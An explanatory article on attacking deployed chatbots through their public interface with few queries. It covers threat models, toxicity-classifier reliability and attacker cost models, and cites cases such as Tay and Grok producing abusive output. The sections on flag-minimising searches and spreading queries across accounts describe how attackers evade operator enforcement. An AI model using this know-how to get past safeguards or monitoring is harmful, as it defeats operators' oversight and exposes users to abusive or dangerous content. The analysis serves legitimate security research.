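# Attacking a deployed chatbot's safety through its public interface with few queries

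## What an outsider can see and do

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. Nearly every current chatbot uses a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The model writes its reply one token at a time. Companies train these models further to refuse certain requests, and many also run separate programs called filters. An input filter checks the user's message before the model answers, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. If a filter classifies a text as breaking the rules, it flags the text, and the user usually gets a block or a stock refusal. The operator may also put standing instructions, called the system prompt, at the start of every conversation.

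To a member of the public, the whole system is a single box that takes in text and returns text. They can type into a chat window or write a program that sends messages through an API (application programming interface, the channel a company opens to other people's software). An attacker who wants the chatbot to produce text the company forbids has to start with this access. In security research, the chatbot under attack is called the victim, and a query is one message to the victim and its reply. Automated attacks vary widely in how many queries they need, and some need thousands. An outsider who pays for each query and could lose the account has to manage with few.

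People have been getting chatbots to misbehave in public for about a decade. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds, on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours, the account had gone from repeating racially charged messages to composing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research apologised on 25 March and wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

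Users drew homophobic and other discriminatory remarks from Lee Luda, a chatbot made by the Seoul start-up Scatter Lab, which suspended it on 11 January 2021, 19 days after launch. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* (2021) reports that Luda had around 400,000 users, while The Star's *S. Korean online chatbot suspended for hate speech* (2021) reports more than 750,000. Scatter Lab had tried to keep Luda from responding to certain words and phrases, but it conceded that this kind of filter could not prevent every inappropriate conversation.

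In March 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, for "vulgar" comments, and it posted abuse about the Hillsborough and Munich disasters (OECD, *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Offensive and Harmful Content About Football Tragedies*, entry dated 8 March 2026). Liverpool and Manchester United complained to X, and the British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible" (Sky Sports, *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*).

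Users of Luda and Grok seem to have got harmful output largely by asking for it. These incidents show that the harm occurs, but they are weak evidence about what a patient attacker could do against a chatbot that refuses.

### Gradients, and what remains without them

Someone who holds a copy of the model has a much easier time. A neural network is a long calculation governed by millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Suppose the attacker picks a quantity L to raise, say the probability that the model gives a certain reply. The gradient of L is a list with one entry for each number in the input, and each entry is the rate at which L rises when that number goes up a little:

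gᵢ = ∂L/∂xᵢ

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass. They then shift the input in the direction it indicates, compute the gradient again, and repeat. Without the gradient, they would be changing the input at random.

Images suit this procedure because pixel values vary continuously. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, notes that gradient methods apply to images directly. Text is harder because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". The gradient can only suggest which changes are worth trying, though this still helps a great deal. However, *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) points out that Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a leading gradient attack on language models, needs numbers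 from inside the model, which a chat window does not supply.

An outsider can sometimes estimate a gradient. If the system returns a number f(x) for an input x, one can change a single entry by a small step δ, ask again, and take

(f(x + δeᵢ) − f(x)) / δ

as the estimate for entry i, where eᵢ marks the entry that changed. For an input with d entries this costs d + 1 queries, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries. Research on image classifiers put a good deal of work into bringing that cost down. Some of it gave up on gradients altogether, and *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) reserves the name "gradient-free" for searches of that kind. For chatbots a wider sense is more useful: a gradient-free attack uses only the system's visible responses and never its weights or gradients.

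How far such an attack gets depends on what the responses contain. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes three restrictions that attackers of real image classifiers face: few queries, only some of the classifier's scores, or only the chosen label. The researchers worked around such limits well enough to fool a commercial service, Google's Cloud Vision API. Later work such as *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget Regimes* (2020) calls feedback "soft-label" if it includes scores and "hard-label" if it gives only the label.

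A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. Twenty answers can therefore distinguish at most 2²⁰ (about a million) possibilities, and only if each question splits the remaining candidates in half, which an attacker's questions seldom do. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the outcome of each attempt carries about 0.08 bits on average, so the attacker learns very little from a run of failures.

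Chatbots mostly fall somewhere between these extremes. A few APIs return probabilities for the tokens of the reply, which is the closest they come to soft-label feedback. Usually the attacker gets plain text, which is more informative than a label because they can score it with their own program to see whether one failed attempt came closer than another. A refusal provides much less information, and a block provides even less. In either case, the user often cannot tell whether the model declined, an input filter stopped the message, or an output filter withheld a finished reply. Sky Sports reporters had this problem with Grok. When some requests for "vulgar" comments drew no response, they could conclude only that xAI had potentially programmed it not to reply to some wording.

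### Goal, knowledge, access and budget

A threat model describes what an attacker wants and what they have to work with. For an attack on a chatbot, it needs to cover the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system, access to it, and query budget.

Attackers' goals differ more than the common word "jailbreak" suggests. Some attackers want toxic speech, which *Why So Toxic?* (Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022) defines as offensive language that involves hateful or violent content. A single sentence of it is a success, even if it makes no sense. Other attackers want forbidden assistance they can use, such as working instructions for a crime, and a reply that sounds compliant but gets the substance wrong is useless to them. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues therefore have a judge model grade each reply from 0 to 5. Their main measure counts only grades of 4 or higher as successes, because at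 that level a competent person could act on the answer with modest further research. Strictly, a jailbreak is a message written to make a chatbot give an answer it was trained to refuse, and the chatbots of 2022 could produce toxic speech without one.

Other attackers try to affect what other people read. In a private chat, a person who gets a chatbot to produce an insult is the only one who sees it, unless they share it. But when the chatbot posts in public, as Tay and Grok did, or learns from its conversations, one person's messages affect what strangers read. A success rate measured for one of these goals is poor evidence about the others.

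Attackers are usually classed as white-box, black-box or gray-box by how much they know about the system. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. They explain that researchers study this unrealistic scenario mainly to test systems against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and uses the same interface as everyone else. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. An outsider may gain partial knowledge without any effort when a company publishes details of its system. In July 2025, after an earlier Grok scandal, xAI announced that it would publish the chatbot's new system prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

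An attacker's access is the kinds of input and output available to them, and their budget is how many queries they can make. One API call can carry several turns of conversation, and Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues count the call as the query. A study that sends four turns through a chat window would therefore report a different number of queries than a study that sends four turns in one API call, for the same amount of text.

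A real attacker's query budget is the number of queries they can send before money, rate limits or a ban stops them. Researchers usually fix the budget in advance, separately for each target. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget Regimes* defines it as the maximum number of queries per input, and counts the attack on that input as a failure if it hasn't succeeded by then. An attacker with 50 forbidden requests and a budget of 20 queries for each may send 1,000 messages, and the operator sees all of them, possibly coming from a single account.

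The threat models of 2022 and 2026 compare as follows.

| | Si and colleagues | Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A toxic reply to a non-toxic query | A complete or nearly complete answer to a harmful request |
| Knowledge | A separate body of text, unlike the victim's training data | Public lists of harmful requests; nothing about the victim's training or its particular defences |
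| Access | Reply text, one message at a time | Reply text, with several turns allowed in one call |
| Budget | No fixed number, but an expectation that providers limit queries | A fixed maximum of attempts for each harmful request |

The target models also differ. The chatbots in the 2022 study would talk about almost anything, whereas the 2026 threat model assumes a model with extensive refusal training, possibly behind filters whose settings the attacker does not know.

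### Harmless questions with toxic answers

A toxic reply may or may not follow a toxic message, and the two situations call for different defences. Si and colleagues separate them with a toxicity classifier, a program that scores a text for offensive, hateful or threatening language. It scores the query and the reply independently, and in their study a score of 0.5 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1, counts as toxic. Every query-reply pair then falls into one of four kinds:

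- non-toxic query, non-toxic reply
- toxic query, non-toxic reply
- toxic query, toxic reply
- non-toxic query, toxic reply

The non-toxic-to-toxic rate is the share of all message-reply pairs in which a non-toxic message drew a toxic reply. Because it depends on how many of the messages were non-toxic, it can make non-toxic messages look more dangerous than toxic ones. Si and colleagues fed posts from a notoriously abusive 4chan board to BlenderBot-small, a chatbot with about 90 million weights. Toxic posts drew a toxic reply about 11% of the time and non-toxic posts about 7%. But most of the posts were non-toxic, so 5.21% of all pairs were non-toxic-to-toxic and only 3.17% were toxic-to-toxic.

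Harmless-looking queries that draw toxic replies nonetheless give the operator the most trouble. An input filter can flag a toxic query, and anyone who reviews the account will find a record of abuse. A non-toxic query leaves no such trace, and a filter strict enough to stop it would also stop many people who ask similar things in good faith. Those people can also trigger the toxic reply by accident. The operator has to catch the toxic reply itself or change the model so that it does not produce one.

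Deployed chatbots can produce harmful output without being asked for it. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler, in some cases without any prompt for such material, Engadget reported. xAI blamed an update that had reintroduced old instructions, so the operator caused this failure rather than an attacker, but an input filter would have had just as little to detect in those prompts.

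"Non-toxic" here means only that a query scored below the toxicity cutoff. Several of the example queries that Si and colleagues print are pointed questions about Jews or Israel, with scores as high as 0.491, just under the cutoff. A human moderator might well have looked more closely at those. Others are bland by any standard, and they are the evidence for a real blind spot.

### Closed world and open world

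An attacker can find queries of this kind by sending many messages to a chatbot and keeping the ones that work. The number of queries sent to the victim depends heavily on whether the victim is the chatbot used for this search. In the closed-world setting of Si and colleagues, the attacker collects data from a chatbot and then attacks the same one. In their open-world setting, the attacker's data does not come from the victim, so success depends on transfer, meaning whether a message prepared on one model also works on another.

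The closed-world tests took far more than a few queries. Si and colleagues sampled a million posts each from 4chan and Reddit and ran them through two chatbots, BlenderBot-small and TwitterBot. Nobody could do that to a commercial service unnoticed, and they say a provider would probably limit the number of queries in a given time, which is why they ran the open-world tests.

"Open-world" here means only that the victim is an unseen model. The three victims were BlenderBot-medium, BlenderBot-large and DialoGPT, chatbots that anyone could download and run. None of the tests used a live service, so they involved no rate limits, bans or unknown filters. The paper's claim that the attack "can be seamlessly deployed against real-world chatbot systems" is an extrapolation from these tests.

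The victim chatbots were also fairly similar to the one that supplied the data, although Si and colleagues describe the open-world chatbots as unrelated to those that supplied it. They report that the data for these tests came from TwitterBot, which has the same design as BlenderBot with more layers. BlenderBot-large shares that design too, and BlenderBot-medium is a compressed version of BlenderBot-large. DialoGPT is the most distant of the three, but it also learned from Reddit conversations, as TwitterBot did at an earlier stage of its training. These similarities probably make the attack look somewhat more effective than it would be against unrelated chatbots.

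Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues come closer to the outsider's position. In their transfer tests, the attacker prepares messages on an openly available model, then sends them unchanged to the commercial APIs of closed models and cannot adapt them to those models. However, the attacks seek forbidden assistance, and the results do not carry over to toxic speech.

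## How toxicity is scored and how far the scores can be trusted

Si and colleagues had millions of sentences to classify as toxic or non-toxic, too many to read, so they used Perspective API, a free classifier made by the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. They calculated every non-toxic-to-toxic rate from Perspective's labels, so the classifier's errors affect the attack's measured success rate.

### From a sentence to a verdict

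A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have rated. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive someone out of the conversation. This is much broader than the hateful or violent language that Si and colleagues had in mind. According to VentureBeat, three to ten people rated most comments in one of Jigsaw's public datasets. If seven out of ten raters call a comment toxic, the classifier's target is 0.7. Training adjusts the classifier's weights until its outputs come close to these targets, and it can then score any new sentence from 0 to 1.

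The meaning of the score is disputed. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject that reading in *Bye Bye Perspective API* because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection of half toxic and half non-toxic text, unlike any real conversation. On either account, a reply that scores 0.9 is not necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.6.

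Text is classified as toxic if its score passes a threshold. Si and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, and other researchers use 0.7. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more toxic text. It also reclassifies some borderline queries as non-toxic, so the non-toxic-to-toxic rate could rise or fall.

### High agreement, many wrong labels

To check Perspective's accuracy, three of the researchers independently labelled 950 queries and replies from all five chatbots, and the majority vote was treated as the correct label. The paper reports 92.9% pairwise agreement "with the toxicity scores", but Perspective's precision was only 0.53, meaning that nearly half of the texts it labelled toxic were not. Its recall was 0.64, so it missed about a third of the toxic texts.

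These figures are compatible because toxic sentences were rare. The paper does not report the counts, but if 92.9% is the agreement between Perspective and the human majority, the counts must have been roughly as follows.

| | Humans: toxic | Humans: non-toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective: toxic | 47 | 41 |
| Perspective: non-toxic | 26 | 836 |

The paper's wording makes it unclear whether 92.9% is how often Perspective agreed with the annotators or how often the annotators agreed with one another. However, the reconstructed counts imply a correlation of about 0.54 between the human labels and Perspective's labels, which matches the paper's value, so the reconstruction is probably close. The 836 easy cases account for almost all of the agreement. A program that labeled every sentence non-toxic would have matched the human labels 92.3% of the time without detecting any toxic sentences.

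Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, allows for this problem:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The three annotators reached a kappa of 0.63, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement. If about 8% of the sentences were toxic, this means that when one annotator called a sentence toxic, another agreed about two times in three. Some of Perspective's error therefore comes from people disagreeing about what counts as toxic.

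### A different judge, a different success rate

Si and colleagues also scored the replies with a dialogue safety classifier, which labels each text safe or unsafe, and with a public list of offensive words and phrases. The table shows the results for the basic attack and a refined version of it.

| Victim and attack | Perspective | Dialogue safety classifier | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, basic | 8.27% | 3.70% | 0.00% |
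| DialoGPT, refined | 10.70% | 3.27% | 0.00% |
| BlenderBot-large, basic | 6.67% | 5.80% | 0.10% |
| BlenderBot-large, refined | 9.90% | 8.63% | 0.20% |

The same DialoGPT replies give a success rate of 10.70%, 3.27% or zero, depending on the judge. If anything, the gap is slightly wider than these figures suggest, because the Perspective column excludes replies to toxic queries and the other two include them. After the refinement, the success rate against DialoGPT rose under Perspective but fell under the safety classifier. The two classifiers give nearly the same results on BlenderBot-large.

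The word list finds almost nothing because a chatbot can be hateful in ordinary words. Of the other two, the safety classifier is more conservative, with a precision of 0.78 against the human labels but a recall of only 0.27. A third classifier, ToxicBert, had a precision of 0.43 and agreed with Perspective on 96% of the sentences. Two classifiers can easily agree that often when most of the text is harmless, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right about the toxic sentences.

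### Correcting the rate

If precision and recall are known, the observed rate can be corrected. Precision times the number of flagged replies gives the number of replies that are both flagged and really toxic. Recall times the number of really toxic replies gives the same number. Therefore:

true rate = observed rate × precision / recall

For the basic attack on DialoGPT, this gives 8.27% × 0.53 / 0.64, or about 6.8%. The change is small because the false alarms and the misses largely cancel out. The correction fixes only the total, and close to half of the replies counted as successful are still ones that people do not consider toxic.

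The 6.8% figure also depends on the assumption that Perspective is as precise on DialoGPT's replies as it was on the 950 sentences. Those sentences included both queries and replies, and both ordinary Reddit comments and the output of an attack. Precision depends on how common toxic text is. In the reconstructed table, Perspective flags 64% of toxic sentences and 4.7% of non-toxic ones. If those two rates held everywhere, its precision would be 12% if 1% of texts were toxic and 85% if 30% were.

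*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) avoids this dependence with an older formula from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) replaces precision with specificity, the share of non-toxic texts that the judge correctly passes:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With a specificity of 0.953, the formula gives a rate of about 6.0% for DialoGPT. For BlenderBot-medium, where Perspective flagged 3.27% of replies as toxic, it gives a negative number. A share of replies cannot be negative, so Perspective's false positive rate must have been lower on that chatbot's replies than on the pooled sample.

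The safety classifier provides another check. On BlenderBot-large, correcting for precision and recall lowers Perspective's figure from 6.67% to 5.5% but raises the safety classifier's from 5.80% to 16.8%. Toxic queries made up less than 8% of the total, so leaving them out of Perspective's figure cannot explain the difference. At least one classifier's error rates must have differed here from those used in the correction.

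Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same weakness in tests unrelated to safety. He summarises a judge by recall plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. One judge scored 0.38 on biology answers from one language model and 0.09 on those from another. In the same subject, a correction that used shared error rates for the two models confidently ranked them in the wrong order. A corrected success rate therefore depends on the quality of the human labels behind it, which need to come from the same attack on the same victim.

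### What classifiers miss and what they over-flag

The errors follow a pattern. In one of the disagreements that Si and colleagues print, Perspective did not flag a sentence that disparages Black people without using an insulting word, though the annotators marked it as toxic. In another, Perspective flagged a mild remark about looking silly that the annotators did not mark as toxic.

The first sentence is an example of implicit toxicity, which demeans people through stereotype, sarcasm or coded language. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective and OpenAI's. All five missed too much implicit hate speech and over-flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that argue against hate, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly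 better than the other three.

Perspective also has no access to the conversation. If a user asks whether some group deserves to suffer and the chatbot answers "yes, of course", the answer alone contains nothing toxic for a classifier to detect. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, according to the 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues. This limit hardly mattered for the one-sentence replies of 2022, but a current chatbot can write several pages.

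Fortune (2017) reported an early example of this over-flagging, in which "I am a gay black woman" received a toxicity score of 87% while "I am a man" scored very low. A person familiar with Jigsaw told the magazine that the classifier had learned to associate such phrases with abuse because comments containing them were often abusive. According to the 2026 review, later researchers found that Perspective also over-flags African-American English, and that it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97.

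These biases matter for the 2022 results because many of the queries were about race, religion and politics. Replies on these subjects name minorities, which can cause false alarms, but they are also likely to express prejudice without slurs, which the scoring can miss. The published rates don't show which error was larger. The bias also affects how queries are scored, since a prejudiced question in polite words may count as non-toxic.

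### Which judges researchers use now

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw accepted new usage requests only until February of that year and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues counted 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models, and they have published its scores for 5.9 million texts for later researchers to compare against. The documentation of garak, a program for testing language models, still lists detectors that depend on Perspective.

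Even before the shutdown, scores from different years were hard to compare because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing every change. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of sentence openings, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. An unchanged chatbot could therefore have seemed safer in a later study.

The main alternatives to Perspective API have related problems. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on datasets from Jigsaw, which also makes Perspective. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI may change the underlying model without changing its name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, open models built for moderation, accept a written policy, so whoever writes the policy defines toxicity.

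Many researchers now score replies with a general language model, which reads each reply along with written instructions and returns a label or a grade. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues graded their jailbreaks this way. Some comparisons with human labels look reassuring. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a language-model judge and a human annotator agreed with a kappa of 0.86 on whether 185 replies complied unsafely, whereas a detector that searched for fixed phrases missed most of the unsafe ones. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept speech, compared a judge with human annotators on 500 replies. The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 43 safe ones, which raised the apparent unsafe rate from 37.2% to 45.2%.

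*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found automated scoring much less reliable. In its tests of five attacks on four open models, people labeled 6,642 replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. They found only 1,437 of these, about 22%, to be harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other automated judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

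The two kinds of result are consistent because the samples differ. A mixed sample contains many plain refusals, which any judge gets right, just as the 950 sentences contained a lot of harmless chat. The *Coin Flip* sample contains no plain refusals that the first judge had recognised. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that language-model judges separate refusals from harmful answers well but overrate vague replies that promise an answer and never give one. Attacks produce many such replies, so their reported success rates are probably too high.

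The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with 50 requests for forbidden assistance. One attack's success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted, 62.7% when a trained classifier judged the replies, and 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing they were. In 31 of 50 replies to this attack, Vicuna had only repeated the request in English. The language model was clearly nearer the truth there, but it was not always the strictest judge. For another attack, it gave a success rate of 37.3%, while the classifier gave 0%. Without human labels, the disagreement doesn't show which judge was right.

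Most of this evidence concerns help with forbidden requests, and it is a poor guide to how well the same judges recognise toxic speech. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that agreement between judges varies with the kind of harm and the definition of safety.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. Many studies count a request as a success if the judge flags any one of several replies. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 4.7% of harmless replies, as Perspective seems to have done in 2022, and its errors are independent. Over 20 harmless replies, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.953²⁰, or about 62%. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that made up to 10,000 attempts per request ranked first of five against one model, but last once the researchers multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision. They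 could not correct for recall, because nobody had labelled the replies that the judge marked harmless.

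## What a query costs the attacker

Each query costs the attacker a little money and takes a little time, and some queries put the account at risk. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) lists what limits the number of calls an attacker can make to a commercial language model: the attacker's funds and the provider's usage quotas, rate limits, monitoring and enforcement of its terms of service. Much depends on how well the attacker can get round the provider's measures. The paper is about distillation, training one model on the replies of a stronger one, but an attacker trying to elicit toxic speech faces the same limits.

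Libon and colleagues do not count anything the attacker does on their own computer toward the effort of an attack. This makes it appealing to prepare on a stand-in model, which the attacker can run freely in place of the victim. They also count the number of calls separately from the number of different messages the attacker has available. A good message takes work to write but almost none to resend.

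### Money, time, flags and accounts

Companies usually charge for API use by the token, with one price for text sent and another for text returned. The token price of a query is then

tokens sent × input price + tokens returned × output price

and for a short exchange it is tiny. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), reported in February that an automated search for a way past two companies' filters took about $330 and 660,000 queries in one case and $210 and 800,000 in the other, on accounts exempt from bans. At those prices, a thousand queries cost 50 cents or less. Money would hardly have limited an ordinary attacker here, but the number of queries would have.

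A rate limit caps how many messages an account can send in a given period, so an attack that needs more queries takes longer. If the limit were 20 messages an hour, 70 queries would take three and a half hours, and 660,000 would take nearly four years.

An attack also takes working time, which varies with the harm the attacker is after. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from around the time of GPT-5 about UK AISI's tests of leading models, Davies reports five hours of work for a jailbreak on biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

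A flag has no immediate consequence for the attacker, but after enough of them the operator may slow down, suspend or ban the account. Attackers often cannot tell how close they are to a ban because they may not know which messages were flagged. Well-intentioned researchers may face the same penalties. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Gleave et al.) points out that probing for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies, and that safe-harbour protections for security researchers may not clearly apply to jailbreaks.

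After a ban, the attacker needs a new account, and how hard it is to get one depends on what the provider requires at sign-up. A second email address is easy to get, a second phone number or payment card is harder, and most people can't get a second verified identity.

### Waiting for a success

Suppose that every query has the same chance p of success, whatever happened before. The attacker sends one query, and with probability 1 − p they are back where they started. The mean number of queries m therefore satisfies m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives

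m = 1/p

The mean is not a safe budget, because an unlucky attacker can wait much longer. The chance that n queries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 90% chance of at least one success, the attacker needs this to be no more than 0.1, so

n ≥ ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p)

In 2022, Si and colleagues measured toxic-speech success rates on chatbots that were not the source of their data. The table applies both formulas to two of those rates.

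| Chance of success per query | Mean wait | Queries for a 50% chance | Queries for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.27% | about 31 | 21 | 70 |
| 10.57% | about 9 | 7 | 21 |

At the lower rate, an attacker who stops after at most 31 queries has a 64% chance of success. The table probably overstates the chance of success against any particular target, because success chances differ between requests and an average hides the hard ones.

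Even so, these numbers are small. A person could type 70 messages in an afternoon, and they would cost little at any plausible token price.

Comparable rates exist for current models, but for weapons rather than toxic speech. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt defeats a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the rate for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 164 attempts on the first model and 40 on the second for a 90% chance of at least one success. Some attacks take several turns, so the number of messages would be higher.

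### When a flag ends the account

Nobody gets to send 164 such messages from one account if the operator bans it after the third. Consider the strictest policy, in which the first flag ends the account. Each query now succeeds with chance p, draws a flag with chance f, or does neither. Assume for the moment that a query cannot do both. A query that does neither leaves the attacker with the same account and the same odds, so only the first query that does one or the other matters. The chance that it is a success is

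p / (p + f)

With p at 3.27%, the results are as follows.

| Chance of a flag per query | Success before the ban | Mean queries per account | Mean accounts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77% | 23 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 25% | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 6% | 1.9 | 16 |

The mean number of queries before a success is still about 31 in every row. Bans only spread those queries over more accounts. If a query costs q and an account costs a, the mean cost of one success is

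(q + a(p + f)) / p

At invented prices of one cent per query and $5 per account, the queries cost 31 cents in total. The accounts cost about $6.50 if 1% of queries are flagged and about $81 if half are. Unless accounts are nearly free, the attacker's total cost depends mostly on f, the share of queries flagged.

The harmless-looking queries of 2022 therefore have another advantage, since an attacker who sends only such queries could keep the same account for a long time. Asking openly for abuse may draw a flag on every other message.

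Most operators presumably tolerate more than one flag, since filters also flag innocent people. If the account survives until flag number k, the attacker fails only when k flags arrive before the first success. The chance of success becomes

1 − (f / (p + f))ᵏ

With half of all queries flagged and a ban at the tenth flag, it rises from 6% to 47%. Allowing ordinary users several flags before a ban therefore helps attackers a good deal, and the operator cannot easily limit that allowance to ordinary users.

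The calculation changes if the operator also flags the successful reply. Suppose first that the operator notices the toxic reply only after the user has read it. The attacker's chance of getting one toxic reply stays the same, but the operator bans the account immediately afterwards. An account then yields at most one success. Without that flag, it would yield p/f successes on average before its ban, or 3.3 when f is 1%. The limit matters little to someone who wants a single screenshot of a hateful reply, but a lot to someone who needs a long series of forbidden answers.

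Now suppose that an output filter catches a share r of the toxic replies before the user sees them, and that each catch counts as a flag. Successes fall to p(1 − r) and flags rise to f + pr. The sum of the two is still p + f, so the chance of success before the ban is

(1 − r) × p / (p + f)

A filter that catches 90% of toxic replies would cut the 77% in the table to under 8%. The 3.27% rate counts replies that Perspective scored as toxic. An operator who ran Perspective on every reply with the same threshold would have blocked all of those replies, and only toxic replies that Perspective missed would have reached the attacker.

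### Expensive flags and cheap silence

Studies of attacks long counted all queries equally and treated the attack with the fewest as the best. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argued that this count is incomplete, because only flagged queries can trigger throttling or suspension. They found that existing attacks drew so many flags that they would probably fail against a real security system. Their own attacks drew 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flags but needed more queries in total, some moderately more and others far more.

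The title alludes to an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. In a building of 1,024 floors, starting in the middle and halving the range with each drop takes ten drops and breaks about five eggs. Climbing one floor at a time from the bottom breaks only one egg but takes about 512 drops on average. If a broken egg counts as much as 1,000 safe drops, the total is about 5,000 for halving and 1,500 for climbing. If it counts as much as 100, halving has the lower total.

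Attacks on image classifiers, which most of this research concerns, often look for a boundary in the same way, and roughly half of their queries land on the flagged side. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, put the trade-off into one formula:

total cost = flagged queries × c* + unflagged queries

c* is the cost of a flagged query relative to an unflagged one. Older attacks implicitly set c* to 1. The attacks of Debenedetti and colleagues effectively treat it as infinite, since they accept almost any number of unflagged queries to avoid a flagged one. Salmani and colleagues designed searches for the values in between. With c* at 1,000, ordinary binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as their version.

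Reportedly, a user on the social network X can post up to 2,400 times a day and loses the account after roughly 5 to 10 violations. An attack that draws flags on half of its posts would reach a limit of ten violations after about 20 posts. An attack designed to minimize flags may make a million unflagged posts for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged posts would use up ten accounts, and the unflagged posts about 400 if the attacker opens a new account whenever the old one reaches its daily limit. On these figures, a flag uses up a tenth of an account and an ordinary post uses up 1/2,400 of one, so their ratio, c*, is 240.

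The same attacker could wait until the next day instead of opening a new account. A million posts would then take more than a year, and c* would depend on how much the attacker minds waiting, so it would vary even for a single website.

The savings that Debenedetti and colleagues achieved may not carry over to chatbots, because someone who tries one prepared message after another is not searching for a boundary in this way. The formula still applies. With the invented prices used above and a ban at the tenth flag, a flagged query costs one cent plus a tenth of a $5 account, about 50 times as much as an unflagged query. A study that reports only the total number of queries therefore leaves out most of the attacker's cost.

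### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

The research nonprofit FAR.AI has tried to estimate the attacker's cost in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models in June and July 2026 with requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. They looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that work on at least 75% of the requests in one of these domains. They did not test for toxic speech.

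The researchers drew 1,000 combinations of known techniques at random from a very large number of possible ones and tried them on each model. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Total spending averaged about $58 per jailbreak found for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

These averages imply total bills of roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini, but the search also took many queries. The first stage alone tested each combination with 40 requests, for a total of 40,000 queries to each model. The search therefore used more than 600 queries for every universal jailbreak it found against Grok and more than 2,200 for every one against Gemini, so an outsider limited to a few dozen queries could not have run it.

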